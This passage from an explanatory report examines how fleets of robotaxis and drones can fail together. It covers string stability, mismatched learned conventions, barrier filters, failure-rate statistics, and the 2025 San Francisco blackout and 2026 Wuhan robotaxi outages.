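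### Small disturbances in a line of cars

When the car ahead slows slightly, a car with adaptive cruise control slows too and then settles at a steady speed and gap. Engineers call such a car stable. String stability is a stricter property, which belongs to a whole line of cars: a disturbance at the front has to shrink as it travels backwards. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, treat the speed change of the car ahead as an input and the speed change of the following car as an output. The size of the output divided by the size of the input is the gain. It depends on the frequency ω of the disturbance, because a car may respond differently to quick and slow changes. The condition for string stability, as *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle* (2022) gives it,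 is

$$|H(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{for all } \omega > 0,$$

where H is the car's speed response.

The ten aircraft in the earlier spacing example had a gain of 1.1. In a line of cars with the same gain, a 1 m/s dip in speed at the front grows to about 6.7 m/s (1.1²⁰) at the 20th following car, even though each car is stable alone. In a test with one leader and one follower, the follower's speed would dip by 1.1 m/s, which few passengers would notice.

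A common model of cruise control shows where the extra slowing comes from. The car's acceleration is

$$\dot v = k_1(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2(v_{\text{lead}} - v),$$

where s is the gap, η the gap at standstill, t_h the time gap that the car tries to keep, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it corrects errors in gap and speed. Without sensor delay, the gain stays below 1 at every frequency if

$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2.$$

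With k₁ and k₂ both at 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 1.05. The car is stable but amplifies an oscillation with a period of about 21 seconds by 12 per cent. It would need a time gap of about 2.3 seconds to meet the condition. A car that keeps a fixed distance at all speeds has a time gap of zero, so it can never meet the condition. *Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (2018) finds that even perfect communication between neighbouring vehicles is not enough by itself to remove the problem.

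Gunter and colleagues drove seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles and fitted this kind of model, with delay, to the recordings. All seven were string unstable. They then put seven identical cars behind a leader. A slowdown of 6 mph at the front grew to 25 mph at the back, increasing by an average factor of about 1.23 per car, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off. That car had a driver who could take over, but a robotaxi would not.

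Some instabilities are too slight to show up in a short test. *NOVA* (2026) derives a car-following rule that is stable for a single car but string unstable for disturbances with periods longer than about 39 seconds. At a period of 90 seconds, each car amplifies the disturbance by only 0.65 per cent, but it grows by a factor of 1.14 over 20 cars and would grow by a factor of about 1.9 over 100. An examiner measuring one car would struggle to distinguish a gain of 1.0065 from 1.

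Real traffic often breaks up long lines of vehicles. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) describes a test in which seven cars with cruise control drove almost 500 km on public roads and had trouble staying together because other drivers cut in. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, also calculated that a string-unstable line of moderate length can still damp some disturbances. These findings are less reassuring for a large robotaxi fleet, whose cars may gather on the same roads. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted one car-following model to recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles and simulated mixtures of the two. Automated followers were more prone to amplify slow disturbances in most conditions examined,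 and the effect accumulated when they drove in clusters. A regulator who looked only at capacity would still have approved these vehicles, because they raised the road's capacity at medium and high speeds.

String stability is also the best example of a fleet property that an authority can secure one vehicle at a time. In a single lane where each car responds only to the one ahead, the gain of the whole line is the product of the individual gains, so it is below 1 if every car's gain is below 1, whoever built the cars. *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability* (2025) proves more general results, giving conditions on each vehicle that guarantee string stability for lines of any length. An authority could therefore add a limit on gain to the tests for a single car. The line's gain can stay below 1 even with a few older cars above that limit, since ten cars with a gain of 1.1 and ten with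 a gain of 0.9 at the same frequency have a combined gain of about 0.90.

### Demand that differs from the test

Traffic can differ from test conditions even when no unfamiliar controller has joined it. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) trained signal controllers for nine junctions on one uniform demand pattern, with 400 vehicles an hour arriving on every outer road. They then tried eight patterns, including one from drone recordings of traffic in Athens. Retraining on mixtures of the eight chosen to be difficult shortened queues by up to 51 per cent in the worst cases.

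Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026) conducted a larger study, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, in which they trained controllers for 25 junctions on 11 patterns of demand. With one common training method, the average queue was 94.5 vehicles, but the worst pattern produced a queue of 250. Retraining against difficult mixtures of the patterns cut these figures to 16.7 and 33.7, but the retrained controllers also had more than twice as much training, which may explain part of the improvement. An examiner who saw only the original average would have had little idea of how long the worst queue was, even though the controllers had trained on every pattern.

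An applicant can deal with this by testing more patterns of demand. Other companies' controllers are harder to include in a test because the applicant usually cannot obtain them.

### Two policies at a narrow passage

Two robotaxis, one from Company A and one from Company B, arrive at the same time from opposite ends of a street that parked vans have narrowed to one lane. Company A trained its policy among copies of itself, and the copies learned to let the car from the north go first. Company B trained its policy the same way, but its copies learned to let the car from the south go first.

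| Car from the north | Car from the south | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The northern car goes and the southern car waits |
| B | B | The southern car goes and the northern car waits |
| A | B | Both go and meet in the middle |
| B | A | Both wait |

Each company could simulate a million encounters between its own cars without a failure, but every encounter between cars from different companies fails. Emergency braking would probably prevent a crash in the third row, but the cars would then block the street.

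Researchers record such results in a cross-play matrix. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines its entries as

$$X_{ij} = J(\pi_i, \pi_j),$$

the return when policy i meets policy j. The diagonal holds the results of each policy with its own copies, and a convention mismatch appears as a good diagonal with poor values elsewhere. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), the contrast was extreme. Policies for the card game Hanabi scored 23.97 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with partners from separate training runs. One policy would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take the hint as an instruction to play the second.

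Hu and colleagues reduced the mismatch by relabelling the colours at random for each player during training, so no policy could attach a secret meaning to a particular colour. Together with another change to the training, this raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 22.07. A developer could swap north and south at random in the same way for the narrow passage. The policy would then have to rely on something both cars can observe, such as which is closer to the gap.

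*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that three-player Hanabi was harder with three separately trained policies than with two copies of one policy and one of another. Ten approved driving policies would form 55 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, counting those that repeat a policy. If each company ran several software versions at once, there would be more combinations.

Drone racing resembles traffic more than a card game does, although the drones compete. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four racing policies together, which avoided one another almost perfectly by taking complementary lines through the course. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average before crashing. The policies had learned different roles,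 and four copies of one role got in each other's way, which may surprise a regulator who expects identical copies to be the easy case.

Training the policy against varied opponents, including its own older versions and policies trained by other methods, worked much better. Drones with the resulting policy completed about 91 per cent of the course in real four-drone races. In simulated races with eight drones, twice the number in training, the figure fell to 56 per cent. Varied opponents therefore helped the policy handle unfamiliar behaviour but did not make it safe at every density.

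### Evidence from driving policies

Some driving research finds no mismatch. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared five independently trained policies in simulations based on Boston and Singapore, and found that they succeeded about as often with one another as with copies of themselves. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that policies from very large-scale self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself, cope with partners that were absent from their training.

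This is the best evidence against the fear that separately trained fleets will be incompatible. The result makes sense because lanes, traffic rules and the positions of other cars settle most encounters without any private convention. But the five policies came from the same training method and differed only in their random starting points, while policies from two companies would also differ in their rewards, sensors and simulators. An average success rate may also be based on very few encounters in which only a convention can decide who goes first.

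Other results show that driving policies do adapt to traffic made up of copies of themselves. *CounterPlay* (2026) took a policy trained with 100 billion steps of self-play and trained it further based on its failures. The policy's score improved by 10.0 points among recorded vehicles that replayed their original movements, but by only 5.7 points among cautious versions of itself, which suggests that it had more left to correct in unfamiliar traffic.

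Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in another simulator with conventionally programmed traffic. Cars driven by these policies became blocked in 17 per cent of the scenarios. In one of the two typical situations, the car pulled out to pass a stopped vehicle and met an oncoming vehicle. Both braked in time, so the encounter would pass a collision test, but neither then did anything to clear the road.

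Sharing a policy does not necessarily prevent stand-offs. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots with the same learned policy stalled in front of a 1.5-metre doorway, each yielding to the others. The researchers restored the flow with a conventional planner that temporarily controlled a few of the robots. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) explains that when two robots approach a doorway at the same speed and distance, one must change its speed by a factor of about two for both to get through without stopping. If both robots have the same policy and the same measurements, nothing determines which one should change speed.

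### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can make the dependence between vehicles explicit with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component guarantees, provided that its assumptions about everything outside it are true. For example, a car's contract might guarantee that it will not hit the car ahead, assuming that car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. Two components are compatible if each one's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions. At the narrow passage, the contract for company A's cars includes the assumption that a car from the south will wait, but the contract for company B's cars does not guarantee this. Comparing the two contracts would reveal the conflict before the cars met.

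In a single lane, the guarantees can build on one another from front to back. The lead car's guarantee limits its braking, the second car's guarantee depends on that limit, and so on. A roundabout has no lead car, so if every car's guarantee depends on the car ahead, the reasoning is circular. All the contracts could then be formally correct even though every car violates its guarantee.

Computer scientists escape the circle by using time. Suppose both guarantees are true at the start, and each car's guarantee for the next moment depends only on what the other has done so far:

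$$G_2 \text{ up to } t \Rightarrow G_1 \text{ at } t+1, \qquad G_1 \text{ up to } t \Rightarrow G_2 \text{ at } t+1.$$

Neither car can then be the first to break its promise, so both keep their promises indefinitely. This reasoning works for guarantees that something, such as a collision, will never happen, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each of two cars promises to enter the passage once the other has gone through, both can keep their promises by waiting forever. At least one car needs a promise that does not depend on the other. In aircraft collision avoidance, the tie-break by transponder address provides such a promise.

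A learned policy's assumption about other vehicles is hard to write down because it includes whatever the training partners happened to do, and the developer may never have listed those habits. The developer can at least record the ranges that occurred in training, such as how hard other vehicles braked and how long they waited at a gap, and state them as the assumption. Run-time assurance could then monitor whether other vehicles stay within those ranges on the road. But if separate authorities approve two companies' vehicles, someone still has to compare the contracts, and neither authority has that job.

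### Control barrier functions

Instead of trusting a policy's habits, a designer can put a filter between the policy and the vehicle. One method for building the filter is a control barrier function, a number B(s) that is positive or zero when the state s is safe and negative when it is not. The filter permits an action a only if

$$\nabla B(s) \cdot f(s,a) + \gamma B(s) \ge 0,$$

where f(s,a) describes how the state changes and γ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which B is changing. B may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and so never becomes negative. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one.

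Suppose one drone hovers while another flies towards it, the minimum separation is 10 metres, and B is the distance minus 10. With γ at 0.5 per second, the moving drone may approach at up to 10 metres per second when it is 30 metres away, but only 1 metre per second at 12 metres. This B assumes that the drone can change speed instantly, so a real aircraft needs a B that accounts for braking and turning.

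The guarantee also assumes current information. For example, the moving drone might start from rest 30 metres from the other drone and always fly at the highest permitted speed, but with a distance measurement that is two seconds old. It would cover 20 metres in the first two seconds and reach the other drone after four seconds, even though the filter applied the inequality correctly throughout, because the filter was using an outdated distance.

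Designing B by hand is difficult for complicated vehicles, so researchers have trained neural networks to supply it. Others build safety into the policy's training. The standard formulation, set out by Kushwaha and colleagues, limits the expected total of a cost such as collisions, so a policy can meet the limit and still collide occasionally. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, instead train groups of agents to aim for zero violations, and report a 100 per cent safety rate in experiments with small drones. They also warn that adding a filter to a finished policy can produce deadlocks. These results were measured on particular tasks, however, and a learned barrier function generally has no proof that it is correct in every state.

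### When the constraints conflict

A filter that works for every pair of aircraft can still fail for three. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which any two of the aircraft could avoid a collision, but the three together cannot keep their distance, because turning away from the second takes the first towards the third. Researchers call such a state a "leaky corner". Finding every leaky corner would mean analysing every group of aircraft together, and the computation grows too fast for that.

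Choi and colleagues therefore try to keep aircraft out of such situations. Their design has three layers. A policy trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning chooses the route and speed, and tries to avoid being near more than one other aircraft at a time. A second program finds the neighbour that poses the most urgent threat. A barrier filter then corrects the policy's action, taking only that neighbour into account. The researchers calculated the barrier function from the equations of motion instead of learning it.

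During the first half of training, the policy flies without the filter so it can learn to reach its destination. The researchers then switch the filter on and gradually increase the required separation. They also penalise an aircraft for approaching others when more than one is within the range where constraints could conflict. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, this range is 4,600 feet.

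They tested the design in simulations of air taxi traffic around San Francisco Bay, with a required separation of 1,500 feet. They had trained the policies with four aircraft. The table gives averages over 25 runs. "Too close" means the share of recorded data in which aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart.

| Training | Merging, 8 aircraft: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing, 16 aircraft: travel time | Crossing: too close |
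|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| With filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| With filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full design shortened journeys by about a third in both cases, but its safety results were mixed. Lost separation fell by more than half in the merging traffic but hardly at all where the routes crossed, and it never reached zero. Training with the filter but without the penalty more than doubled lost separation at the crossing, so adding a filter that works for pairs does not necessarily make the group safer.

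Simulations of small drones gave better results. The layered design, again trained with four drones, had no near collisions with eight. A method that learned its barrier function had near collisions in 9.1 per cent of the recorded data with eight drones, up from 0.04 per cent with four. The comparison somewhat favours the layered design, because only that design had an accurate model of how the drones move.

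Choi and colleagues state that their formal guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft. Their analysis is also two-dimensional, so it does not let aircraft climb or descend to avoid a collision. In the real flights, three small drones got their position data from a laboratory motion-capture system instead of their own sensors. The researchers did not study the effect of limited communication range.

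### Guarantees outside the laboratory

The basic version of the filter assumes that both aircraft run it and solve the same calculation, so each can predict what the other will do. Another version assumes that the other aircraft will do the worst thing it physically can. This protects against an unknown vehicle if the assumed limits on its speed and manoeuvres are correct, but it requires much more space, so a robotaxi that planned this way for every nearby vehicle on a busy street might never move.

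| Method | With unknown vehicles | With delayed information | With large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain below 1 for every car | The guarantee for the line lapses, though cars with a low gain still help | Valid if the gain was measured with the delay included | Valid for any length of line in one lane |
| Learned convention | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee, and groups of three can be worse than pairs |
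| Assume-guarantee contracts | Valid only if the vehicle satisfies the stated assumptions | Valid if the contracts allow for the delay | Valid if all the contracts fit together |
| Barrier filter that expects cooperation | No guarantee | Valid only if the design includes the delay | Proved for pairs |
| Barrier filter for the worst case | Valid within the assumed physical limits | Valid only if the design includes the delay | Proved for pairs, with conflicts possible among three |
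| Learned barrier function | No general proof | No general proof | Measured safety can fall sharply |

The methods that work for large numbers of vehicles restrict how the vehicles affect one another, either by keeping them in a line or by specifying what each may rely on. None of these methods yet provides a safety proof for dense traffic with crossing routes, late messages and learned policies from several companies. An authority would therefore have to rely on simulation and in-service data, at least for the combinations of vehicles it expects to be common.

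### Assurance methods for groups

Safety engineers have begun to write procedures for assembling such evidence. The best-known procedure for a single trained model is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages cover the model's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a reusable pattern of argument for the safety case. AMLAS starts from hazards already identified at system level, so if that analysis considered one robotaxi on its own, the resulting argument will cover only that robotaxi and not the fleet.

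AERoS, which researchers in Bristol and York published in 2023, adapts the six stages to the emergent behaviour of robot swarms, meaning group behaviour that no individual robot's program specifies. The developer writes safety requirements for the swarm as a whole and verifies that the swarm meets them. In the worked example, robots store and return visitors' jackets in a cloakroom. A requirement there could limit how many robots stand still in a walkway at once, even if each has stopped safely.

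Robotaxi approval lacks that kind of requirement. A company could use AERoS to argue that its own fleet will not block a hospital entrance, and would have to test the fleet to support the claim. The method is harder to apply to two competing fleets. A swarm normally has one developer, who can choose the requirements, inspect every robot's software and change it when a test fails.

No road or aviation regulator appears to have accepted either AMLAS or AERoS as a sufficient means of compliance. A manufacturer could still use them to organise part of its safety case, since the UN regulation leaves engineering methods largely open. The approval authority would then judge the argument and its evidence without presuming that following the method is enough.

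## How much evidence a fleet supplies when its vehicles share one policy

The rarer a failure must be, the more simulation and service data an authority needs. How much of that data a fleet supplies depends on whether a thousand vehicles with the same policy provide a thousand separate tests of it.

### Failure-rate targets

Aviation has the strictest numerical target. Under the guidance for large airliners, each failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

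Airspace planners set a target level of safety for the traffic as a whole. When authorities cut the vertical spacing between airliners at high altitude from 2,000 to 1,000 feet, they used a limit of five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from lost vertical separation. They checked that the traffic met this limit using a collision risk model and measurements of how accurately aircraft hold their altitude.

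Road vehicles have no comparable target, so companies and researchers usually compare the crash rates of automated vehicles with those of human drivers. In the United States, a little more than one person dies in crashes for every 100 million miles driven.

### The rule of three

If failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

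$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three in statistics, an examiner who sees no failures in 3,000 hours can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. Showing the same for the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year accumulate 3 million hours a year, so they would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

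| Benchmark | Approximate rate | Event-free exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |
| Fatal accident from lost vertical separation | 5 per billion flight hours | 600 million hours |
| Death on US roads | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| Serious-injury crash in cities where robotaxis operate | 0.2 per million miles | 15 million miles |

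A robotaxi company can drive the road distances, but no aircraft maker could fly enough hours to demonstrate the aviation figures, so aircraft engineers calculate the failure rate from the rates of the parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A trained policy has no parts with known failure rates. Ordinary software has the same problem, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993. The standard for airborne software therefore sets requirements for how developers build and check the software, and does not assign it a failure rate.

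### Robotaxi crash records

Waymo has published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. A peer-reviewed 2025 study, written largely by its own staff, covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports. They took human crashes from police records in the same areas, left out motorways, and adjusted the human figures for unreported minor-injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (95 per cent confidence interval, 39 to 99 per cent).

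The company updates the comparison on its website. By the end of September 2025, the comparison covered 127 million miles and showed about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of police records and found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Claims data avoid the problem of unreported crashes, though they include only crashes for which somebody sought payment.

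Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than human drivers do on similar streets. They are weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers at the national average would be involved in only one or two deaths over 127 million miles. The results also combine many software releases, so the total distance overstates how far the current version has driven.

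For a fleet, the largest omission from crash rates is harm without a collision, such as a robotaxi holding up an ambulance for half an hour. The confidence intervals also treat crashes as independent events, which is reasonable for collisions at different junctions on different days but not for crashes caused by a fault that affects every car at once.

### Reaching rare events by simulation

Simulation can reduce the driving distance needed by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out very close to the car in one encounter in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of those cases. The collision rate is then one per million encounters, so an engineer who samples ordinary encounters would need about 50 million runs to see 50 collisions.

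With importance sampling, the engineer makes the dangerous situation appear in half the runs. A thousand runs then contain about 500 dangerous encounters and 50 collisions. Because these encounters are far too common in the sample, each collision receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{0.00001}{0.5} = 0.00002,$$

where p is the frequency of the situation in real traffic and q is its frequency in the test. Fifty collisions with this weight, divided by 1,000 runs, give the correct rate of one per million. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2023 that a learned version of this approach made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

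A related method, splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. The engineer finds runs in which the gap falls below ten metres, restarts from those moments to find runs in which it falls below five, and continues towards a collision. If there are six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of a collision is one in a million, but the engineer only has to look for one-in-ten events at each stage.

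Both methods depend on how well the simulation matches the road. If pedestrians step out five times as often as the engineer assumed, the true collision rate is five times the estimate. If the simulator makes the car's brakes too strong, some collisions won't occur in the simulation. When a policy affects the traffic around it, p also changes with the policy, unlike in the encounter models behind ACAS X.

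Neither method can reveal an event that the simulator does not contain. An engineer who simulates one robotaxi at a time can run a billion encounters without learning what happens when 800 robotaxis request remote help within the same hour. To estimate how often this would happen, the engineer would have to model the fleet, its support staff and the city's power supply, but there are few records for estimating how often they fail together.

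### Correlated vehicles

A company that runs one policy across its fleet has an advantage, since every mile is evidence about the same controller. Sharing a policy doesn't by itself make those miles redundant. If one car brakes for a cyclist in Phoenix on Monday and another brakes for a cyclist in Los Angeles on Thursday, the two encounters test the policy under unrelated conditions, and both help estimate its crash rate.

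The difficulty arises when one condition affects many cars at the same time. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n observations come in groups of m, and any two observations in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The formula gives the number of independent observations that would estimate the average as precisely as the correlated ones do. If 100 cars in one city on one evening have a correlation ρ of 0.05 because they share the weather, the network and the policy, they count as 100/5.95, or about 17 independent cars. A thousand cars under the same conditions count as fewer than 20, which is the limit (1/ρ) for any number of cars.

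Observing more evenings adds much more evidence than observing more cars. A hundred cars over 365 evenings supply 36,500 observations in groups of 100, equivalent to about 6,100 independent ones if the evenings are unrelated to one another. But if a thousand cars drive for a year without a blackout, their 3 million hours of experience cannot reveal a fault that appears only during one.

The rule of three has the same weakness. If every failure stopped the whole fleet, a year in which 1,000 cars each operated for 3,000 hours would count as only 3,000 hours, the same as for a single car. The upper limit on the failure rate would be one per 1,000 hours, compared with one per million hours if the cars failed independently.

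### Common-cause failure

Engineers in the nuclear and process industries often represent shared failures with one number, β, the fraction of a unit's failures that affect all similar units at once. If a robotaxi fails at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour and 1 per cent of its failures are shared, the whole fleet fails at a rate of

$$\beta\lambda = 0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}.$$

If failures were fully independent, the chance that two particular cars fail in the same hour would be 10⁻⁸. The shared 1 per cent raises it a hundredfold. For 100 particular cars, the chance with independent failures would be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so in practice shared causes account for all the risk of a mass failure.

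Ordinary reliability records hardly reveal this. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, some car would fail on its own about once every ten hours, while the whole fleet would fail together about once in 114 years of continuous operation. A company could have excellent figures for individual breakdowns whether β is zero or 1 per cent. To show from experience alone that fleet-wide failures are rarer than one in a million hours, it would need 3 million hours of fleet operation, or about 340 years, and adding cars would not shorten that time.

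The result therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to know in advance. Standards for industrial safety equipment estimate it with checklists of questions, such as whether two channels share a power supply or a maintenance team, and typically arrive at values of up to 10 per cent. If a shared policy has a flaw triggered by a condition that every car meets at once, β could be close to 100 per cent. Human drivers also have shared failures, for example on the first icy morning of winter, so it is fairer to compare the fleet's β with theirs than with zero.

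### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted this precaution when its service was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

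In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that some signals had failed by noon and that its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help, and more than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself.

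A small shortage of staff can cause a long queue. If 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. If cars send 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. These staffing figures are invented, but Waymo describes the same mechanism. The backlog stops growing only when so many cars are stopped that few are left to send new requests.

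The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold.

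The two accounts differ. Waymo reported no notable problems early in the afternoon, but firefighters who reached the failed substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. At a hearing on 9 January, the company referred to a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In the later filing, it said it knew of two cars that responders had moved by hand, while the city had documented at least four. Most of the city's reports date from 6 to 8 p.m., after the service had closed to passengers.

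The totals also measure different things. Waymo's 1,593 stops include ordinary ones, such as waiting at a congested merge, and the company gave no figure for a normal Saturday. The city's 42 incidents are almost certainly an undercount, because its staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. SFMTA infers that as many as 64 stops ended with someone retrieving the car, but Waymo's retrieval count includes cars parked out of the way. The blackout raised emergency calls by about 40 per cent, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the robotaxis added.

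Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It has also introduced a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power, which reduces the number of requests. The company argued that the commission had no safety issue left to address. San Francisco asked for mandatory emergency plans that are tested jointly with the city and expand as the fleet grows. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should now demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake.

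### What California changed

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules that partly implement an earlier law. The rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to report immobilised vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message. The department can also restrict the size of a company's fleet, which lets it act on a hazard that grows with the number of cars.

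The response time addresses the hotline problem directly. The order to leave an area is less certain to work in another blackout, because a car that has lost its connection cannot receive the order and a car waiting for a remote worker may be unable to move.

The California Public Utilities Commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August. Its staff had asked for more information about protecting riders during major disruptions, and the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) finds Waymo's answer responsive. San Diego's transit agency, citing the blackout, had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled the protest out of scope because they were reviewing only whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's existing requirements. They said that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the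 Department of Motor Vehicles.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had its largest driverless operation in Wuhan. On a Tuesday evening, many of its cars there stopped in the road. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), the police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officers to the scene along with Apollo Go staff. In a statement early the next morning, the police said that nobody was injured and blamed a suspected system failure.

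One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when the car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's calls to customer service went unanswered and that after about 30 minutes a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The journey, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic.

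Another passenger saw an on-screen message promising staff within five minutes, waited ten and then pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger whose emergency calls were repeatedly cut off and who phoned customer service more than 20 times before getting through.

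Nobody has published an official count of the cars. The common figure of at least 100 comes from a traffic officer in a video, as Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) notes. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives 80 to 100, and 김's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) reports dozens. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars. The police reported that nobody was hurt but did not mention these collisions in their statement.

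The cause is also unsettled. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社 states, without giving a source, that a lost cloud connection triggered each car's stopping procedure. A city transport official promised on 2 April that the findings would become public. In September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go still had not disclosed the cause or the changes it had made.

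Both cases show how much a fleet can share besides its policy. In San Francisco, the cars followed a precaution that the company had chosen, and too few people were available to answer them. In Wuhan, the published accounts point to a communications problem, although the cause is undisclosed and could be something else. Neither case shows a fault of joint training, and no public evidence suggests that the cars in either fleet had learned to rely on each other's behaviour.

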